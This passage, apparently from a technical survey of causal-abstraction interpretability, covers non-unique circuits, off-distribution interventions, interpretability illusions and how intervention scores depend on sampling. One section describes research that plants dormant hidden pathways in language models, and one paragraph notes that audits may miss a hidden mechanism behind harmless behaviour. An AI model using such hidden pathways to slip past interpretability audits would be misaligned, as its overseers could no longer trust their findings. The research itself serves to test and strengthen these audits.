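The example might seem to describe GPT-2 small. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits for the name task while penalising connections that an earlier circuit had already used. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. Each circuit gives the right name every time when the researchers set all other connections to zero. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could forbid any one of them and still find another good circuit. They conclude that researchers should stop treating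 such a circuit as *the* mechanism behind a task.

This is a good argument against assuming that a working circuit is the only one, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally runs two complete mechanisms side by side. In the two-pathway example, removing $A$ leaves $B$ working perfectly. But when Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from GPT-2 and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit therefore either needs some of the 96 connections it shares with the first or works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

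Swaps in two separate places may affect the same mechanism, even when each changes the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. In three small language models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question usually made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where copying all 12 changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

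The neurons' effects roughly add up, so the two subsets are probably parts of one signal, each large enough to tip the answer. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer. They existed for 13 of 15 such questions, but for only 4 of 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs another test.

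### What further interventions can decide

Testing more interventions can rule out explanations that had a perfect score, but it can't restore one that already failed. This is because an explanation that passes a large set of tests also passes every smaller set within it. For the same reason, when several explanations pass, researchers can't narrow them to one by removing tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions when several pathways could produce the same behaviour. The interventions we needed were easy to identify in the two-pathway example. In a large network, a second pathway may matter only for some inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which swaps would reveal it. He and colleagues state the general limit in terms of probability. An experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if the available interventions can distinguish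 the real mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false.

More swaps won't help us choose between the two explanations of the addition network, because both already predict every swap correctly. We also can't refute the rival by changing the unused neuron directly. Under the rival's map, raising that neuron's activation counts as raising the copy of $a$ and lowering $T$ by the same amount. The rival therefore correctly predicts that the total stays the same.

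We could still reject the rival because it relies on a neuron that the network never uses. If we delete that neuron, only the original explanation still passes the test. This seems like a good reason to prefer the original, but the definition of causal abstraction allows explanations that rely on unused parts of a network, so we would be adding a rule to it.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

That rule favors simplicity, which scientists in every field use to choose between theories that fit the same data. It gives a sensible answer for the addition network but a misleading one in the two-pathway example, where the smallest circuits each leave out a pathway that affects the output under intervention. It is therefore safer to use simplicity to choose among explanations that have passed the swap tests than to use it in place of those tests.

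Preferring simpler explanations often still leaves several candidates. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it involves one more node.

We also have to decide how to measure simplicity. Compare two formulas that both passed in the second XOR network, with $A$ and $B$ now standing for the two inputs:

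$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \qquad\qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big)$$

If we build formulas only from "and", "or" and "not", the first formula needs four operations and the second needs five. If we also treat NAND and NOR as basic operations, each needs three. So whether the first formula is simpler depends on which operations we treat as basic, and the network doesn't determine that choice.

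### When two explanations count as the same

These two formulas are one explanation in two notations, so it is odd to treat them as rivals. They use the same neurons and split each neuron's activations in the same way. The group of activations labelled "NAND is true" in the first formula is labelled "AND is false" in the second, and both formulas give the same predictions for every swap.

To make this judgement in general, Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR formulas are equivalent, because exchanging "true" and "false" turns a map for one into a map for the other. The two explanations of the addition network are not equivalent, because the version with only two hidden neurons implements the one with $S$ but can't implement the one with $T$, even though both fit the version with three neurons.

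If different placements of an algorithm count as the same explanation under this criterion, Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings reduce to at most two explanations. That count is more useful to someone who wants to know how a network computes XOR. The separate placements are still important for editing the network, which requires knowing every place where a value matters.

We can't list every network that implements an explanation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They alter parts of a network that don't affect the task, which produces variants that presumably have the same explanation. They then measure how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an explanation, the variants of one should resemble the other network about as much as they resemble their original. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

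They tested the score on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the ones that look for duplicates. On the task about names, the scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

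The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, so it may help researchers apply what they learn about a small model to a larger one. But it doesn't show what either model is doing, and its result depends on how detailed the explanations should be and which alignment maps they may use. The networks don't determine these choices, so we have to make them before we can decide whether two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva prove that if we may choose any level of detail, all networks with the same outputs become equivalent, because they share the explanation that only lists those outputs. Allowing every alignment map has much the same effect, as the theorem about unrestricted maps implies.

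### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Many philosophers of science would say that we don't need a single correct explanation. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a system. Both explanations of the addition network allow precise control of the output. But if an engineer deletes the unused neurons, only the explanation with $S$ will still be useful.

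Méloux and colleagues also compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. The comparison fits the two XOR formulas well, but it fits $S$ and $T$ less well because some networks implement one and not the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows researchers to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, but treats which explanations then do best as an objective fact about the network. If several tie for best, researchers should report all of them. In the two-pathway example without interventions, they would report that either pathway is enough and that the evidence fits both. Someone who believes that the network has one true algorithm can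 accept this, since they also need evidence that singles it out.

This seems right for claims about what a network does, but isn't enough for claims about what it doesn't do. He and colleagues mention audits that look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour. An auditor may find an explanation that contains no such mechanism and passes every swap test, but if other explanations could also pass, the auditor can't conclude that the mechanism is absent. In the two-pathway example, someone who finds $A$ and disables it may believe that the network can no longer pass on its input, when $B$ still does.

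Non-uniqueness therefore doesn't restart the regress for the claim that something is *a* correct explanation. With the allowed maps and the interventions fixed, the explanation with $S$ either agrees with the network or doesn't, and the success of the explanation with $T$ doesn't change that. But we can't call an explanation "the correct explanation" without further argument. We would have to show that no other explanation passes the test, or choose among those that pass by some further standard, such as simplicity or usefulness. We would then have to defend that standard on other grounds, because all the explanations that pass already agree with the network under every matching intervention.

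## When interventions put the network in states it never reaches by itself

In the two-pathway example, the decisive tests set $A$ to 1 while $B$ stayed at 0. No input produces this state, because both nodes copy the input. The tests correctly showed how the system responds to it, but we may learn little from that response about how a network handles its ordinary inputs.

Some swaps avoid the problem. In the addition network with two hidden neurons, swapping $u$ from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) sets the neurons to 12 and 6, the same values they take on the input (4, 5, 3). When the inputs are digits, every possible sum $a + b$ can occur with every $c$, so swapping $u$ always produces a state that some input also produces.

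*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a special case. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. Measuring from the centre, we take a source at the right edge, $(r, 0)$, and a base at the top, $(0, r)$. If we copy the first neuron from the source and keep the second from the base, we get $(r, r)$. This point is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, although each neuron separately takes the value $r$ for some point inside the disc or on its edge.

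They prove that swaps of single coordinates stay inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. For a convex set, this means it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, removes the problem only if the activations form a box along the new axes.

Real activations rarely seem so tidy. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including a version of DAS, on language models. They measured how far the changed activations were from the natural distribution, which is the activations a network produces on ordinary inputs. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural samples.

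A component's effect can depend on the rest of the network's state. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate of a component's effect also includes its interactions with other components. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, components that matter only when others are in a particular state can look unimportant, or more important than they are.

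### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a changed state divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution. Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if the later layers ignore it. Let $\psi$ be the part of the network after the changed layer, and $X$ a set of natural activations. The changes that $\psi$ ignores are

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

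In the addition network with a third neuron, every change to $h_3$ alone belongs to this set, because no later part of the network uses that neuron. Similarly, if later layers depend only on a quantity's sign, a swap can give it an unusual size without changing the output.

Divergence is pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output under an intervention. The network may then give the predicted answer through a mechanism it doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

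Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that reads four numbers, $z_1$ to $z_4$, and has three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75z_1 + 0.25z_2 + 0.5z_4 - 0.5)\\
\text{unit 2} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 0.5)\\
\text{unit 3} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4)
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The circuit adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the score is above 0. Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding this difference to a class-B state is a common way to try to turn it into class A.

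| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0] plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to class A both times. For [0, 0, 1, 0], the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. For [0, 0, 1, 1], it comes from unit 1, which the circuit also uses for one of the natural class-A states. Someone who looks only at the answers would count both as equally successful.

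An interchange intervention can activate the hidden unit too. Copying $z_2$ from [0, 1, 1, 0] into [1, 0, 1, 0] gives [1, 1, 1, 0], and unit 3 outputs 1. The answer is still class A, so nothing looks wrong.

The damage may appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a number from the context and a third class, C, to the circuit. After the first change in the table, the circuit outputs C once the context number exceeds 0.75, whereas in the natural states the number would have to exceed at least 1.25. Tests with context numbers below 0.75 would not reveal the difference.

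To check whether divergence caused an effect, Grant and colleagues move the changed state to the nearest point between the natural class-A states. Unit 3 then becomes inactive and the answer returns to class B, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But the check gives the same result for the change that worked through unit 1. Both changed states move to [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], the average of the two class-A states. This point has a score of 0, and no input produces it. In this circuit, the check can't distinguish an ordinary mechanism from a hidden one.

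### An earlier dispute about what counts as success

Researchers had argued about hidden pathways before Grant and colleagues gave them a general treatment. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x, 0, x) \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Nothing reads $h_1$, so it is disconnected from the output. The neuron $h_2$ is dormant because it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if something changed it. Only $h_3$ carries the signal.

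Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If we swap $h_3$, the hidden state becomes (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we swap the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected neuron $h_1$ with the dormant neuron $h_2$, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is also 5. As with a parasite feature, this second swap reads the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and writes it into $h_2$. Ordinary inputs always give $h_1 = h_3$ and $h_2 = 0$, so neither state is natural. The first is harmless because only the disconnected neuron has the wrong value, but the second relies on $h_2$, which ordinary inputs never activate.

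Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and looked for it in GPT-2 small on the task about names. They used DAS to find two directions that carry whether the repeated name comes first or second. One was in an MLP layer, which transforms the activations at each word separately, and the other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that can't directly affect the relevant later components.

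| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100 percent means the preference disappeared on average. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the part that later computation doesn't use, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is illusory and the residual-stream direction is faithful.

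Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the swap in the MLP layer hardly succeeded. It changed 4.2 percent of answers, whereas GPT-2 gets over 90 percent of the examples right, so by the standard of IIA, DAS had found nothing. They also point out that a measure of preference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has roughly halved, but the answer is the same.

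Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in advance by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. This is reasonable for measuring how much a component contributes. But swaps through a hidden pathway didn't change many answers in this experiment, and the illusion would be more worrying if they had.

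In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the test for an illusion. In the copying network, they remove the unread part of the good direction, $h_3$, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction appears to fail. The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6. But this calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we first rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, both directions give 5. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't separate the good direction from the illusory one, at least in this network.

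In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change a model's factual answers, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Wu and colleagues criticise the design because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may match only an algorithm that always returns the source's answer.

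Their deeper objection is to the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect real facts about how a network responds, and they note that the copying network supports more than one correct abstraction. Makelov and colleagues admit that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define. They rely on indirect evidence, including an experiment in which DAS still found an effective direction after they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, which makes it hard to believe that training had put a mechanism there.

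The reply also states that interchange interventions keep activations within the range that inputs produce. This is true when we replace a whole layer, but swapping single directions can produce states outside that range, such as (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1). The later paper by Grant and colleagues shows how common such states are. Christopher Potts co-wrote both that paper and the reply.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

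The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful swaps in GPT-2 had worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made it possible to tell by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two main tasks: choosing "he" or "she" for a person in the sentence, and choosing a singular or plural verb.

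Each planted unit measures the activations $\tilde{x}$ of a later layer along a direction $d$ and computes

$$\text{unit} = \mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot \tilde{x} - t)$$

The threshold $t$ is slightly above the highest value of $d \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore 0 on all these prompts, and the model answers as before. An intervention that pushes the activations past the threshold switches the unit on. Half the units use directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and the other half use directions in which they barely vary.

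The researchers built the pathways in four ways:

- **Silent:** new units affect the answer directly.
- **Hijack:** the planted signal drives one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the signal is spread over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the signal is spread over 128 existing neurons, but each stays within its natural range. Only their combination is unusual.

After every intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways and compared the answers. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it had produced the predicted answer only because of those pathways. The objection to Makelov and colleagues' measure doesn't apply here, because success requires a changed answer.

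### Distance from natural activations is a poor warning

As a precaution, researchers often check that the changed activations still look ordinary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations after its interventions point in nearly the same direction as before and have a similar length. It also finds equally small shifts at a neighbouring position where interventions have much less effect. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats very high similarity as confirmation that the changed activations are still natural.

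These checks can detect general damage to a model, but a small, targeted change to the activations may be enough to activate a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen tested several measures of how far the activations at the intervention site were from natural ones. They scored each measure by how often it ranked an intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success, so random guessing would score 0.5.

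On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related measure used by Grant and colleagues both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small changes alter the answer, while the models' own mechanisms often need larger ones. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. Other measures sometimes did better, but inconsistently.

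Their alternative looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later neuron, they record the range of its activations in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer is lost:

$$\text{Hidden-Pathway Contribution} = \frac{\text{preference lost when neurons stay in range}}{\text{typical preference in natural runs}}$$

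If the preference increases, they count the loss as 0. The test needs natural prompts but not the planted answer key.

In the small circuit with classes A and B, this test gives the right result, whereas moving the state towards class A did not. Unit 3 is always 0 in class A, so keeping it at 0 removes the effect for [0, 0, 1, 0]. The effect for [0, 0, 1, 1] remains because unit 1 has the value 0.25, which also occurs naturally.

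For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and task. These scores are less impressive for the silent pathways, because forcing the new units back to 0 is almost the same as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer.

Scores were much worse on the in-range pathways, which are a harder test. They were between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models and 0.54 on GPT-2's pronoun task, but 0.94 on its verb task. The small circuit shows why checking each unit's range separately can be too lenient. Unit 1 at 0.25 and unit 2 at 0.5 are each natural for class A, but no natural state has both.

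Liu and Chen therefore tried moving the later activations towards similar natural ones before applying the ranges. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but on the pronoun task they were still only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2. The scores are also somewhat unstable, since repeating one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed several by up to 0.21.

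### DAS can prefer a hidden pathway

Methods that search for the best direction are more vulnerable to hidden pathways than a fixed swap, because the search selects for any direction that produces the predicted answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways, then counted the successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. The table gives the range across the silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

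| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

A high IIA would have been very misleading on the pronoun task. The planted pathways were easy for DAS to exploit, though, because Liu and Chen gave them strong effects on the answer. On GPT-2's verb task, where they think the model's own signal is strong, DAS mostly found that signal. In-range pathways accounted for fewer successes than the others on the pronoun task, between 6 and 25 percent.

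They also trained a restricted DAS that couldn't use the 32 directions in which the activations vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. This excluded most of the genuine signal on the pronoun task. The restricted search still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples, depending on the model and pathway, mostly through the planted units. If someone had used it to show that a model stores gender in an unexpected place, the result would usually have been wrong.

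### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied their downstream test to the four models without planted units. They flagged a success if forcing neurons into their natural ranges removed more preference than a model typically has in a natural run.

In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, they flagged at most 0.8 percent of any standard method's successes. They also tried restricted DAS on Pythia-6.9B, excluding only the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the most variable direction. They flagged none of its 2,232 successes over three tasks. The genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

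Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Standard methods again raised no concern, but the restricted search did on the verb task. Liu and Chen flagged 49 of its 154 successes with one of the most variable directions excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. That is about 30 percent of successes in each case, though the search succeeded on only 6 percent of examples. With 32 directions excluded, they flagged 2 of 55. On the pronoun task, they flagged 10 of 71 successes with one direction excluded and 8 of 69 with four.

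All of the flagged cases came from interventions at the last word of the prompt that pushed neurons Qwen normally uses beyond their usual range. This pattern resembles the planted pathways, but Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates. Later parts of a model can compensate when neurons are held in range, which may distort the measurement.

The low rates in the other models are reassuring about silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but not about in-range ones. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through the first three kinds, but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways. The test also covers only neurons in MLP layers at the last word, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other words.

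### Methods for keeping interventions natural

Researchers can also try to keep interventions close to natural activations from the start, instead of looking for hidden pathways afterwards. Grant and colleagues add a second objective when they train DAS. Suppose that, under the explanation, a swap should leave one variable at 9 and another at 3. They average the natural activations for inputs that give the variables these values under the explanation, and penalise the swapped state according to its distance from this average.

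A small penalty reduced divergence in a language model with seven billion weights without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, replacing the usual objective with a version of the penalty reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 percent. The resulting maps also worked better on classes left out of training. This is useful evidence because a map that captures a network's own variables should transfer to new cases.

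But the average can be a bad target. In the small circuit, the class-A average is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which the circuit puts in class B. The method also uses the explanation to choose which activations to average, so it isn't a fully independent check of that explanation. Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Another approach repairs activations after an intervention. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, on one billion activations that language models produced while processing web pages. To repair an activation, they add noise to it and have the diffusion model remove the noise, which moves the activation towards ones like those in the training data. When they steered language models towards a topic or personality trait, the repair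 made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gets a similar benefit without a repair step. It steers activations along a curve fitted to natural activations, which keeps the model's predictions closer to the intended ones than steering along a straight line does.

Fluent text and accurate predictions are good goals for controlling a model, but they don't show that an intervention used the ordinary mechanism. The diffusion model also processes the activations for one word at a time, so it can't detect that the activations for two words never occur together. And since it repairs activations where the intervention takes place, it may miss small changes that activate hidden pathways, as distance measures did.

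As their own remedy, Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 with a penalty on later activations that left the region typical of the predicted answer. On the pronoun task with silent, hijack and distributed pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, so the model's own mechanism was available, but without the penalty DAS had learned to use the easier planted pathways.

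With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, but 92 to 100 percent of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways. The genuine signal was excluded, so the search had little else to find. Liu and Chen advise against trusting such results even with the penalty. They have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

### Whether "natural" belongs to the definition

The equation that defines causal abstraction doesn't require states to be natural, and neither does the usual measure of agreement, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes it. An explanation can therefore pass even if some swaps work through a hidden pathway.

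Some versions of the definition limit the interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* allows only values that come from real inputs or from earlier permitted swaps. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) similarly proves that agreement on interchange interventions amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to certain states. But these limits concern only where each value comes from. In the small circuit, every number in [1, 1, 1, 0] comes from a real input, and the combination still activates the hidden unit.

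Requiring the whole state to be natural would rule out some of the most informative tests, such as the swaps that revealed both pathways in the two-pathway example. Also, if all information passes through the swapped layer and the resulting state is natural, the network gives its ordinary answer to some other input. For example, swapping $u$ in the addition network gives the same output as running the network on (4, 5, 3), because the hidden state is the same.

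The requirement doesn't even rule out either of the two explanations of the addition network with three neurons. That layer stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ along perpendicular directions. We can let $T$ occupy the directions for $b$ and $c$. If we take $b$ and $c$ from (4, 5, 7) and keep $a$ from (1, 2, 3), we get exactly the state for (1, 5, 7) and an output of 13, as the rival explanation predicts. If $S$ occupies the directions for $a$ and $b$, the same kind of swap gives the state for (4, 5, 3) and an output of 12. Both explanations pass every test without the network leaving its natural states.

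If we loosen the requirement, we have to decide what counts as natural. The point [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] is natural if we allow averages of natural states, but not if we allow only states that inputs produce. A state may be common when the network processes web pages in general, yet never be produced by the prompts for a particular task. A rule that only limits each neuron to its own range allows combinations of values that a stricter rule would exclude.

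The network's own behaviour may help with this decision. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) finds that the layers of language models respond differently around natural activations than around artificial ones, and seem to move artificial activations gradually towards more natural regions. This difference could provide a boundary between natural and artificial activations that doesn't depend on a researcher's sample of prompts. But a broad boundary might still include the small pushes that activated planted pathways.

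Grant and colleagues, like Liu and Chen, say that the harm depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway doesn't undermine the claim that a direction can control the output, and Wu and colleagues are right to call the result a fact about the network. But to support the claim that the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs, the swap has to work through the same computation as ordinary runs. Most people who ask how a network reaches its answers want to know what it uses on ordinary inputs, and agreement under swaps doesn't establish that.

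So for claims about ordinary processing, "natural" adds a standard that the definition lacks. Researchers can apply it without an external ground truth, by recording natural activations and repeating an intervention with neurons held in their usual ranges. But they still have to show that their measure of naturalness detects the right thing. Liu and Chen could show that distance from natural activations is a poor measure only because they had planted the hidden pathways themselves.

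## How the score depends on the inputs and interventions sampled

An IIA of 90 percent is an average over the swaps that someone chose to run. Other swaps can give a different number for the same explanation of the same network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes this choice into the score:

$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(X,\,I)\,\sim\,\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[Z(X, I)\big]$$

We draw an input $X$ from the input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an intervention $I$ from the intervention distribution $\Pi$. $Z$ measures how much the network and the explanation disagree after the intervention, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If $Z$ is 1 whenever the outputs differ and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the IIA. The earlier formula for IIA used a single distribution, $P$, for both the input and the intervention.

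### The same explanation at 99 percent and at 69 percent

Asiaee tested the effect of $\Pi$ on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The candidate explanations are smaller networks with 64, 128 or 256 units in place of the 512 neurons in the second hidden layer. They can't be read like an algorithm with named variables, but the test works the same way. Each test uses two images, and each unit of the small network takes its value from the second image with probability $p$. The full network undergoes the corresponding swap. $F$ is the share of tests in which both networks then output the same digit.

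| How the small network was made | Units | $F$ at $p = 0.1$ | $F$ at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge neurons with learned formulas | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random neurons | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| Merge neurons with learned formulas | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |

At $p = 0.5$, none of the smaller networks reached 0.90, probably in part because swapping neurons changes a larger share of the small network's layer than of the full network's. If the small network keeps 256 neurons and we swap 128 of them, half of its layer comes from the second image, but only a quarter of the full network's layer does. At $p = 0.1$ we swap about 26 neurons, and both networks probably still output the digit in the first image most of the time, so this milder test may measure little more than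 agreement on ordinary images.

The choice of $Z$ also affects $F$. In a separate comparison at $p = 0.5$, $F$ was 0.674 when $Z$ recorded only whether the two digits differed, and 0.578 when $Z$ measured how far apart the networks' probabilities for the ten digits were. At $p = 0.2$ and below, Asiaee could not detect a difference between the measures.

Even the order of averaging can change a score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common formula for scoring circuits:

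$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{average gain of the circuit over an empty circuit}}{\text{average gain of the full model over an empty circuit}}$$

Suppose the full model gains 4 on each of two prompts, while the circuit gains 7 on one and 1 on the other. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, but both gain 8 in total, so the circuit's score is 8/8, or 100 percent. If we instead compute the share recovered on each prompt and cap it at 1, as Asiaee does for circuits in GPT-2, the shares are 1 and 0.25, which average to a score of 62.5 percent.

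### What a confidence sequence certifies

Researchers can test only a sample of swaps, so they also need to know how far the sample average may be from the true one. An ordinary confidence interval is valid if they fix the number of tests in advance. In practice they often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee uses confidence sequences instead. These give an interval $C_n$ after every test $n$, with the guarantee that

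$$\Pr\big(\text{the true average lies in } C_n \text{ for every } n\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95 percent probability that all the intervals contain the true average, so a researcher can stop testing at any time. The simplest version gives a margin of 0.046 after 5,000 tests. A version that adapts to how much the results vary needs far fewer tests. For the best small network at $p = 0.1$, it certified a score of at least 0.90 after 64 tests, while the simplest version needed 1,141.

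A researcher may also search for failures, which makes the sample unrepresentative. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the tests. If an intervention comes up five times as often in the search as it would under $\Pi$, each test of it counts for a fifth as much. The weighted average is then still an estimate of the average under $\Pi$.

These guarantees are useful, but they apply only to the average under the stated $\mathcal{D}$, $\Pi$ and $Z$. For the best small network, we can validly certify both a score above 0.90 at $p = 0.1$ and a score below 0.74 at $p = 0.5$. Similarly, on the names task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee certified that restoring three attention heads recovers at least 90 percent of the model's behaviour on average, and that restoring thirteen does too. We can't determine from these certificates which set is the better explanation.

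Asiaee acknowledges this, using the statistical distinction between estimation and identification. Estimation means measuring a chosen quantity reliably from limited data, while identification means showing that this quantity answers the causal question we care about. Confidence sequences help only with estimation.

### Pairs that make a wrong alignment look right

In the addition network with two hidden neurons, neuron $h_1$ holds $a + b + c$, so aligning it with $S = a + b$ is wrong. But this alignment scores 100 percent if we test only pairs in which the base and the source have the same $c$, because the swap then replaces $c$ with the same value. For example, with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 3), swapping $h_1$ gives an output of 12, and the explanation also predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

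$h_1$ scored 10 percent on random digits because 10 percent of the pairs had equal $c$, so we can get any other score by changing that share.

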